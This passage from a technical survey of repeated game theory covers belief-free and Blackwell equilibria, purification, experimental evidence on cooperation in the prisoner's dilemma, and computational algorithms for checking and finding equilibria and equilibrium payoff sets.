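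Robust strategies cannot exploit this: without a public random draw, for almost all payoffs and signal probabilities, every perfect public equilibrium that is also a Blackwell equilibrium uses only pure actions or stage-game equilibria. Even two actions with equal payoffs today usually lead to different signal probabilities, and so to different future play. A folk theorem still holds, with higher minimum payoffs, under two conditions. The signals must distinguish one player's deviations from another's at every pure action profile, and there must be an action profile and a set of signals that becomes less likely when any one player deviates from that profile.

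With a public draw and a separate, independent signal of each player's action, the players can use somewhat more randomisation, and the paper proves a corresponding folk theorem if the signals distinguish each player's actions. Part of its proof also repairs the forgiving profile from the section on public signals, which was an equilibrium only for δ between 0.667 and 0.769. After each period, a public draw restarts the profile in N with probability 1/4. Today's actions then affect the future only if no restart follows, so the constraints are those of the original profile with a discount factor of 0.75δ. This lies in the required range for every δ from 0.889 up to 1, whereas Wolitzky's repair needed a different probability for each δ.

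**Private signals.** This case has the most restrictive result. Suppose that signals are independent given the actions, that every signal can occur after every action profile, and that no two of a player's actions ever give the same stage-game payoff, whatever mixture the others use. Then the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome is the stage-game equilibrium in every period, which in the running game means permanent defection.

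The proof starts from the first period in which someone randomises or uses past signals. Until then the players' private histories are independent, so each player faces a fixed average of the opponent's possible actions. A player would be willing to take different actions against that average over a range of discount factors only if, again, those actions tied in today's payoffs, and the game has no such ties.

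This does not contradict Matsushima's folk theorem for the same kind of signals, because Matsushima finds suitable strategies for each high δ, while a Blackwell equilibrium has to use the same strategies for all of them. The restriction on ties also matters. In a hawk-dove game, whose stage game has a mixed equilibrium, the paper constructs a cooperative Blackwell equilibrium with private signals. Its condition is 4 + 5δ/2 ≥ 5 + 21δ/18, which gives δ ≥ 3/4. The paper prints 18/23, an arithmetic error that does not affect its conclusion.

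### Small private shocks to payoffs

John Harsanyi proposed in 1973 that a mixed strategy can describe players who do not deliberately randomise. If each player's payoffs are subject to small shocks that only that player observes, each may strictly prefer one action while looking unpredictable to the others. A mixed equilibrium is *purifiable* if it is the limit of equilibria in which players choose this way, as the shocks shrink to zero.

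Bhaskar and colleagues tested the memory-one equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in this way, using shocks independent across players and periods. They found that, for almost all shock distributions, none of these equilibria is the limit of memory-one equilibria of the game with shocks.

For two players who use the same strategy, a short calculation shows the difficulty. As before, let A be the advantage of cooperating when the opponent cooperates, and B the advantage when the opponent defects. With one period of memory, A and B do not depend on history. A player whose opponent cooperates with probability y therefore cooperates with probability

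x = F(yA + (1−y)B),

where the increasing function F comes from the distribution of the shocks. After mutual cooperation or mutual defection, both players cooperate with the same probability, so x = y. After a lone defection, one player's probability is x_CD and the other's is x_DC.

- If A > B, a player cooperates more when the opponent is more likely to cooperate. The player with the lower probability would then face the more cooperative opponent, which is a contradiction unless x_CD = x_DC.
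- If A < B, the right side falls as y rises, so only one probability satisfies x = y, and x_CC = x_DD.

The strategy with probabilities 1, 0.875, 0.125 and 0 meets neither requirement. If a strategy meets one of them, the two free numbers, A and B, must still match three different probabilities, which is possible only for special distributions of the shocks.

The result also shows, however, that every fully mixed equilibrium is purifiable if strategies in the game with shocks can depend on the whole past. Bhaskar and colleagues' 2004 draft claimed more broadly that, with finite memory, such an equilibrium is purifiable exactly when both players use the same mixture after every history. The published abstract limits the negative result to one period of memory. Which equilibria survive both payoff shocks and uncertainty about δ is still open, according to *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*.

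### What people do in experiments

The condition x_CD = x_DC also appears in experimental data. In *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, Breitmoser (2013) reanalysed four experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 18 treatments, 748 subjects and about 37,000 decisions. The treatments differed in payoffs and discount factors. Breitmoser used only the second half of each experiment, when most learning was over.

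On average, subjects cooperated with probability about 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after either player had defected alone, and 0.1 after mutual defection. Breitmoser calls this pattern *semi-grim*. The pattern is surprising because tit-for-tat would make x_DC much higher than x_CD. In regressions on the 17 treatments with enough cooperation to analyse, x_DC and x_CD differed significantly in only four, all from the same experiment. Actions from two periods earlier had little systematic effect.

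We can derive when semi-grim strategies form an equilibrium of the running game. Setting the formulas for x_CD and x_DC equal gives

V_C − 3(1−δ) − δV_D = V_D + (1−δ) − δV_D,

and therefore V_C − V_D = 4(1−δ). Since V_C is at most 2 and V_D at least 0, the gap can be at most 2, so δ must be at least 1/2. The probabilities simplify to

x_CC = (V_D+2)/(4δ), x_CD = x_DC = (V_D+1)/(4δ), x_DD = V_D/(4δ).

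All of them are feasible when V_D lies between 0 and 4δ−2. At δ = 0.8, for example:

| V_D | x_CC | x_CD and x_DC | x_DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.813 | 0.5 | 0.188 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.688 | 0.375 |

For general payoffs, the threshold is δ ≥ (T+P−S−R)/(T−S). Unlike the threshold for permanent punishment, it depends on S, the lone cooperator's payoff. In the running game, lowering S from −1 to −2 raises this threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, while the threshold for permanent punishment stays at 1/3. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo had already derived the same formula from axioms and found that it predicted cooperation in experiments. Breitmoser showed that it is also the condition for a belief-free semi-grim equilibrium. First-round cooperation rose with δ and reached about 50% almost exactly at this threshold.

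This is good evidence that the threshold matters, but weaker evidence that people play the equilibrium, because subjects also followed the semi-grim pattern on average in treatments where it was not an equilibrium. Breitmoser attributes this to the average combining different types of player. In estimates of individual strategies, subjects move from always defecting to permanent punishment and then to semi-grim equilibria as δ rises, and about half play semi-grim equilibria at the threshold.

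The sizes of the probabilities fit less well. For a player to be indifferent, x_CC must exceed x_CD by (T−R)/(δ(T−S)), and x_DC must exceed x_DD by (P−S)/(δ(T−S)). In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9, both differences should be 0.37, but the estimates are 0.60 and 0.23. A player facing this average strategy would strictly prefer to cooperate with a partner who was about to cooperate.

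The predicted response to δ is also wrong. Breitmoser shows that one belief-free semi-grim equilibrium survives shocks with the distribution used in logit models, a special case that the general result allows. In the running game, this equilibrium has x_CC = 1/2 + 1/(4δ), which falls from 1 at δ = 0.5 to 0.81 at δ = 0.8, because more patient players need less reward from the opponent for cooperating to stay indifferent. In the experiments, however, cooperation after every outcome became more common as δ rose above the threshold.

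### Defectors who can invade

Heller (2017) raises a different objection in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, proving that a belief-free equilibrium can be *evolutionarily stable* only if it plays a stage-game equilibrium in every period. Suppose most members of a large population follow an equilibrium strategy and a few experiment with another. The equilibrium strategy is evolutionarily stable if it is a best reply to itself and, against any other best reply, earns more than that reply earns against itself.

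The strategy for δ = 0.8 with exact monitoring shows why. It gives every opponent 2, so a player who always defects gets as much against it as its followers get against each other. When two defectors meet, each gets 0, while a follower who meets a defector gets V = −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875V, or −0.67. Defectors therefore do as well as followers against followers and better than followers against defectors, so they take over whatever their initial share of the population. Permanent punishment resists a small invasion because a defector gets only 0.6 against it.

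Evolutionary stability may be too strict a test, since some plausible equilibria fail it. Heller therefore also uses a much weaker test, which an equilibrium fails only if a sequence of invasions leads from it to an evolutionarily stable strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, every belief-free equilibrium except permanent defection fails this weaker test too.

The best defence of these equilibria is a result by Sugaya and Takahashi, reported by Heller, that generically only belief-free equilibria are robust to small changes in the monitoring structure. Strategies that depend on beliefs require players to know how their signals relate to their opponents' signals. Combining the two results, Heller suggests that permanent defection is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that withstands both kinds of change. Stable cooperation is possible if the players can communicate or if their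 private signals are sufficiently correlated. Whether it is possible with independent signals and no communication remains open.

An experiment with private signals by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama also counts against belief-free play. Heller reports that its subjects retaliated more severely when monitoring was more accurate, whereas indifference requires them to retaliate less severely. In the running game with δ = 0.8, V_C = 1.5 and V_D = 0.5, a bad signal should lower the probability of cooperating by 0.25/(1−2ε), which is 0.42 when 20% of signals are wrong and 0.28 when 5% are.

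## Checking and finding equilibria by computer, 1988 to 2026

The examples so far were small enough to work through by hand. With more states or actions, the algebra needs a computer, and the difficulty depends on the task. Checking a given profile only requires solving linear equations. Finding equilibria of a given form requires a search and often the solution of nonlinear equations. Finding every equilibrium payoff requires computing with whole sets of payoffs, usually approximately.

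### Checking a given profile

We start with an automaton, the stage payoffs and δ. The check has five steps.

1. Confirm that all probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 where they should, and that the transition rule has an entry for every action profile in every state.
2. Build the matrix P of transition probabilities when everyone follows the profile.
3. For each player, solve (I − δP)v = (1−δ)u for the continuation values.
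4. For each state, player and action, compute the value of taking that action once and then following the profile. Subtract the player's continuation value in that state to get the gain.
5. Report the largest gain, with the state, player and action that produce it.

Following the profile gives a gain of zero, so the largest gain is never negative. The profile passes if the largest gain is exactly zero. For tit-for-tat in the running game at δ = 0.9, the largest gain is 0.895, which a player gets by cooperating in DC or DD.

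The same rule covers states in which a player randomises. The continuation value there is a weighted average of the values of the actions the player mixes between. If none of these actions is worth more than the average, they must all be worth the same, so we do not need a separate test for indifference. This argument requires non-negative weights, so step 1 is necessary. For example, the impossible solution at δ = 0.3 in the section on mixing probabilities has a cooperation probability of −0.17 but would pass steps 2 to 5.

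Solving a linear system with S states by elimination takes about S³ operations per player. For 1,000 states, that is about a billion operations, which take an ordinary computer about a second. The matrix is the same for all players, so a program can do most of this work once and reuse it. Step 4 adds one test per state, player and action.

Profiles with pure actions require much less computation. Each state then has a single successor, so play from any state eventually enters a cycle. We can solve each cycle with one formula, as we did for the alternation between DC and CD, and then work backwards to the states that lead into it. This takes time proportional to S, which matters for strategies with long memories, because a profile that depends on the last n periods of the running game needs 4ⁿ states, or about a million for n = 10.

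### Rounding errors and ties

As δ approaches 1, the matrix I − δP gets closer to having no inverse, and small errors in the inputs have larger effects on the solution. The usual measure of this sensitivity, the *condition number*, is at most (1+δ)/(1−δ). This bound is 19 at δ = 0.9 and about two million at δ = 0.999999. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so around ten remain correct even at δ = 0.999999.

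A badly chosen tolerance is a more common source of wrong answers. By the ε/(1−δ) bound, a small tolerance can allow a large gain from repeated deviations when δ is close to 1. We can avoid this by dividing every gain by 1−δ, which expresses it in stage-game points. The largest one-shot gain in points then also limits how much any deviation can add to the average payoff.

When the incentive constraints hold with exact equality, no choice of tolerance makes a numerical test reliable. Tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect in the running game only at δ = 1/3, which binary floating point stores as a slightly smaller number. At that number, defecting in CC gains about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a strict test rejects the profile. A tolerance large enough to accept the profile also accepts it at nearby discount factors, where it is not an equilibrium.

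Computing with exact fractions solves this problem. Elimination only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, so if the payoffs, probabilities and δ are fractions, the values and gains are too. For tit-for-tat at δ = 1/3, every gain is then exactly 0. The fractions can become very long in large systems, so it makes sense to use ordinary arithmetic first and exact arithmetic for the close cases. Some thresholds are irrational, so we can only bracket them with fractions. For example, two-period punishment needs δ ≥ (√3−1)/2, and we can show that the profile fails at 0.366 and passes at 0.367.

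### Best replies to automata

A failed check shows that a player can do better, but not how much better. Measuring the gain requires a best reply to the other players' automaton. With their strategies fixed, finding one is a decision problem for one player, which Howard's policy improvement solves. *Rationality and bounded information in repeated games* (Jones and Zhang, 2004) cites a 1988 theorem by Abreu and Rubinstein that if one player uses a pure strategy with n states, the opponent has a pure best reply with at most n states.

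Jones and Zhang extend this to strategies with random actions and to other summaries of the past, such as the number of players who cooperated in the last period. If all the other players base their actions on the same summary, a player has a best reply based on it too. For this to hold, the players must be able to update the summary from its old value and the latest actions, and the summary must identify the game they currently face. The second condition always holds in an infinitely repeated game, but in a finite one the summary has to include the number of periods left.

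The result does not carry over to an opponent who secretly picks one of several automata at the start. The player then has to track the state each possible automaton would be in. With ten automata of four states each, there can be 4¹⁰ combinations of states, or about a million. Ben-Porath showed in 1993 that in zero-sum games, a player with a sufficiently larger automaton can identify which automaton the opponent picked and then play the best reply to it.

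### Enumerating memory-one equilibria

The simplest way to find equilibria is to list all profiles of a given form and check each one. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*, point out that this list grows quickly because the number of pure profiles is the product, over all states, of the number of action profiles available in each state. The running game has 4⁴ = 256 pure profiles with one period of memory and about 4.3 billion with two.

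Usui and Ueda considered only the sixteen profiles in which both players use the same memory-one strategy. The Bellman optimality equations contain a maximum, so they are not linear. Usui and Ueda therefore guessed, for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous period, whether cooperating or defecting is better afterwards. Each guess makes the equations linear and specifies the opponent's strategy. They then solved the equations and checked whether the solution agreed with the guess. For example, if the guess is that cooperating is always better, the opponent always cooperates. Defecting then gives a higher payoff, which contradicts the guess.

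In the table, T, R, P and S are again the payoffs for lone defection, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and lone cooperation.

| Strategy used by both players | General condition | Running game |
|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | none | every δ |
| **Permanent punishment** | δ > (T−R)/(T−P) | δ > 1/3 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | δ > (T−R)/(R−P), with 2R > T+P | δ > 1/2 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | δ = (T−R)/(R−S), with T+S = R+P | δ = 1/3 |
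| **Cooperate only after defecting alone** | δ = (P−S)/(T−P), with T+S > 2P | δ = 1/3 |

With the strategy in the last row, two players who start from a lone defection take turns exploiting each other. The player due to cooperate gets −1 now and 3 next period, and will continue only if this is worth at least as much as permanent defection. The paper prints the condition as δ = (P−S)/(T−S), which would be 1/4 in the running game, but its own value formulas give 1/3. At a discount factor of 1/4, the alternation is worth −0.2 to the player due to cooperate, so that player would defect.

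Usui and Ueda also simulated a player learning the values by trial and error, and report that the results support the theory. The values the player has to tell apart can be close. With payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S and δ = 0.9, cooperating with a win-stay, lose-shift partner who is about to cooperate is worth a discounted total of 40, while defecting once is worth 39.3.

Jones and Zhang had already allowed the two players to use different pure strategies. They computed the best replies to each of the sixteen strategies and looked for pairs that are best replies to each other. They found the five equilibria in the table and one asymmetric equilibrium, which pairs tit-for-tat with the strategy in the last row. In the running game, this asymmetric equilibrium also exists only at δ = 1/3.

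### Solving for values and probabilities together

We cannot list every candidate mixed strategy, because the probabilities can take any value, so Jones and Zhang list the possible patterns of incentives instead. With one period of memory, the continuation values depend only on today's actions, so adding them to today's payoffs gives the same one-period game after every history. Cooperating against a cooperator can be better than, worse than or as good as defecting, and likewise against a defector, so there are nine patterns. For each pattern, they assign an equilibrium of the one-period game to each of the four states, solve for the values and probabilities, and discard solutions that contradict the pattern. This gives ten types of symmetric mixed equilibrium besides the pure ones. The number of cases grows exponentially with the numbers of states, players and actions.

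One of the ten types shows why the equations are no longer linear. Both players cooperate for certain after mutual cooperation, and with probability p after anything else. Call these states N and M. N is worth 2, and we write w for the value of M. In M, a player who cooperates gets

2p + (1−p)(−(1−δ) + δw),

and a player who defects gets 3p(1−δ) + δw. If we know p, both expressions are linear in w, which is the situation when we check a profile. If p is also unknown, they contain the product pw.

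The player must be indifferent, so both expressions must equal w. The second gives w = 3p. Substituting this into the first gives

3δp² − 2δp + (1−δ) = 0.

At δ = 0.8 this equation has two solutions, p = 1/2 and p = 1/6, for which M is worth 1.5 and 0.5. Defecting in N is worth 1.8 in the first case and 1 in the second, less than the 2 from cooperating, so both are equilibria. A linear system cannot have exactly two solutions. At δ = 0.75 the two solutions merge at p = 1/3. For smaller δ no real number satisfies the equation, because the quadratic formula requires the square root of a negative number. This failure differs from one in which the equation has a real solution that cannot be a probability because it lies outside the range from 0 to 1.

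At δ = 0.9 the solutions are about 0.606 and 0.061. Both are irrational, so checking them exactly requires arithmetic with square roots. We avoided square roots in the belief-free construction by choosing V_C and V_D first, which left linear equations for the probabilities.

### When a deviator can find a new partner

Permanent punishment does not work if a player who defects can leave and start again with a stranger who doesn't know about the defection. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Berker and Conitzer, 2024) studies large populations where players can do this. All pairs follow the same planned sequence of actions, and if one partner deviates, both start the sequence again with new partners. To deter deviations, starting again has to reduce a player's payoff, so the best sequence begins with a "hazing" period of low payoffs and then repeats its highest payoff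 forever.

In the running game with δ ≥ 1/2, the best plan is to defect once and then cooperate forever. A new relationship has value 2δ, and the condition for not defecting later is the same as for win-stay, lose-shift. For δ between 0.366 and 0.5, new partners have to defect twice before they cooperate.

For very patient players, Berker and Conitzer reduce the condition to whole-number arithmetic. The *hazing cost* of a period is the amount by which its payoff falls short of the final payoff. The hazing costs accumulated before any period must exceed a player's payoff from deviating in that period minus the final payoff. In one of their examples, the total must exceed 10. One action has a hazing cost of 5 and is always available, and another has a hazing cost of 6 but is safe only once more than 4 has accumulated. The best plan uses the first and then the second, for a total of 11, while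 the first alone would take three periods and total 15.

Checking such a plan takes a few additions, but finding the one with the lowest hazing cost is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every game. The difficulty comes from large payoff numbers. One of the paper's algorithms takes time proportional to the number of actions multiplied by the gain to be deterred, so it is fast when payoffs are moderate. Another finds a plan whose hazing cost exceeds the minimum by at most a chosen percentage, and its running time does not grow with the payoffs.

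### Computing the set of equilibrium payoffs

We can also ask which payoffs are possible in equilibrium. The theory of self-generating sets suggests starting with a set that contains all of these payoffs and repeatedly keeping only those that the current set can generate. Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin turned this into a practical algorithm in 2003. They assume that the players use pure actions, see each other's actions and have a public random draw. The random draw makes the set convex, so the computer can describe it by how far it extends in each of a fixed list of directions. One iteration has four steps.

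1. Find each player's lowest payoff in the current set, and use it as the punishment for any deviation.
2. For each direction and action profile, choose the promised payoffs from the current set that take today's total payoff as far as possible in that direction, subject to the incentive constraints. This is a linear program.
3. For each direction, keep the best result over all action profiles. These distances define the new set.
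4. Stop if no distance has changed by more than a tolerance, and otherwise repeat.

For the running game at δ = 0.5, the computation starts with all feasible payoffs, which form a kite with corners (2, 2), (3, −1), (0, 0) and (−1, 3). Each player's lowest payoff in this set is −1, so this is the punishment for now, even though no equilibrium could give a player so little. A player who is supposed to cooperate would gain 0.5 today by defecting, so the promised payoff w must satisfy 0.5(w + 1) ≥ 0.5, or w ≥ 0. A player who is supposed to defect needs no reward. The table shows the results for three directions.

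| | Start | (C, C) | (D, C) | (C, D) | (D, D) | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's lowest payoff** | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Player 1's highest payoff** | 3 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.83 |
| **Highest total for both** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The 2.83, for example, comes from player 1 defecting alone today. Player 2 must be promised at least 0, and the most player 1 can then be promised is 8/3, so player 1 gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 8/3.

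In the next iteration the punishment is only −0.5, so a cooperator needs a promise of at least 0.5, and the set shrinks further. The lowest payoff is multiplied by δ at each iteration and approaches 0. The limit set has corners (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3), and is the same for every δ from 1/3 up. Below 1/3, a cooperator would need a promise above 2. The two players cannot both get more than 2, so mutual cooperation is impossible. Without it, their payoffs total at most 2, so neither player can be promised more than 2, and only (0, 0) remains.

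Coleman and Sargent run the algorithm in the programming language Julia on another prisoner's dilemma, with δ = 0.75 and 64 directions. The changes shrink by a factor of about 18, which is 1/0.75¹⁰, every ten iterations, and are down to 0.00000005 after 60. If each iteration multiplies the changes by δ, reducing them by a factor of 100 million takes about 65 iterations at δ = 0.75 but more than 1,800 at δ = 0.99.

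The computed set always contains every equilibrium payoff, so any payoff outside it is ruled out. It may also contain payoffs that no equilibrium gives. In the running game at δ = 0.3333, just below the threshold, a tolerance of 0.001 stops the algorithm after seven iterations. The set still contains (2, 2), although the only equilibrium payoff is (0, 0). With a much smaller tolerance, the algorithm would continue and eliminate cooperation in the ninth iteration.

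### Faster and more general methods

Abreu and Sannikov (2014), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring*, give an algorithm that discards most of the points the older procedure keeps. They show that at each corner of the equilibrium set, either the players repeat one action profile forever or at least one player's incentive constraint holds with equality. Their algorithm keeps at most four points per action profile in each iteration, and they prove that it still converges to the exact set. They also prove that the set has at most three corners per action profile; previously, the number was not known to be finite. For the running game this limit is 12, and the actual number is four.

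Knowing how the corners arise also lets us solve for them exactly. In the running game at δ = 0.5, repeating an action profile gives the corners (2, 2) and (0, 0). The corner (M, 0) starts with player 1 defecting alone, and player 2's constraint then requires a promised continuation payoff of exactly 1 for player 2. On the side from (2, 2) to (M, 0), the point where player 2 gets 1 gives player 1 (2+M)/2. Therefore M = 1.5 + 0.5(2+M)/2, so M = 8/3.

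Other work relaxes the assumptions:

- Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov (2020), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring*, let the stage game change over time, and provide software. With more than two players, they show that the set can have infinitely many corners.
- Karabegovic (2024), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*, covers noisy public signals, for two players who use pure public strategies and have a public random draw.
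- Goldlücke and Kranz let players pay each other. The equilibrium set then depends only on the highest total payoff and each player's lowest payoff, which is three numbers for two players.

Payments between players can also make cooperation easier to sustain. In an example from Goldlücke and Kranz, players 1 and 2 get payoffs of 4 and 2 from mutual cooperation, 5 and 6 from their best deviations, and 0 and 1 from permanent defection. Without payments, player 1 cooperates if δ ≥ 0.2, but player 2 cooperates only if δ ≥ 0.8. With payments, player 1 can compensate player 2, so only the sum of the two constraints has to hold, which is 6 ≥ 11(1−δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 0.5.

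Mixed actions are harder to include, because a program cannot try them one by one. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2018), in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*, cover the range of payoffs with squares (or cubes, with more players). In the running game they would start with one square covering payoffs from −1 to 3 for each player. For each square, a solver looks for mixed actions today and promises from the remaining squares that together give a payoff inside it. If there are none, the algorithm removes the square. When it can remove no more, it divides each remaining square into four and starts again.

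Searching for probabilities and promises normally involves products of unknowns. Burkov and Chaib-draa avoid these products in two-player games by letting each player's promise depend only on that player's own action. This version can miss some mixed equilibria without a public random draw, but it keeps all equilibrium payoffs when there is one. With three or more players, the products remain.

The algorithm always finishes and turns each remaining square into a finite automaton from which no player can gain more than a chosen ε by deviating. This guarantee can require a very fine grid. The proof bounds the gain from deviating by 2l/(1−δ), where l is the side of a square. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.9, l must be at most 0.0005, which takes 13 rounds of division and up to 67 million squares if the algorithm removes none. In practice it can stop earlier, because it tests the automata directly. The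 result is still only an approximate equilibrium. For example, at δ = 0.3333, permanent punishment meets the standard for ε = 0.01 because defecting gains only 0.0001, but no exact equilibrium with cooperation exists.

If the players care only about their long-run average payoffs, finding one equilibrium is easier than finding all of them. Littman and Stone showed in 2005 how to find one quickly in any two-player game, by combining a repeating cycle of actions with temporary punishments. Berker and Conitzer report that the problem is hard with three or more players, although programs can often solve it quickly in practice. It becomes easy again if the players can coordinate their random actions when they punish.
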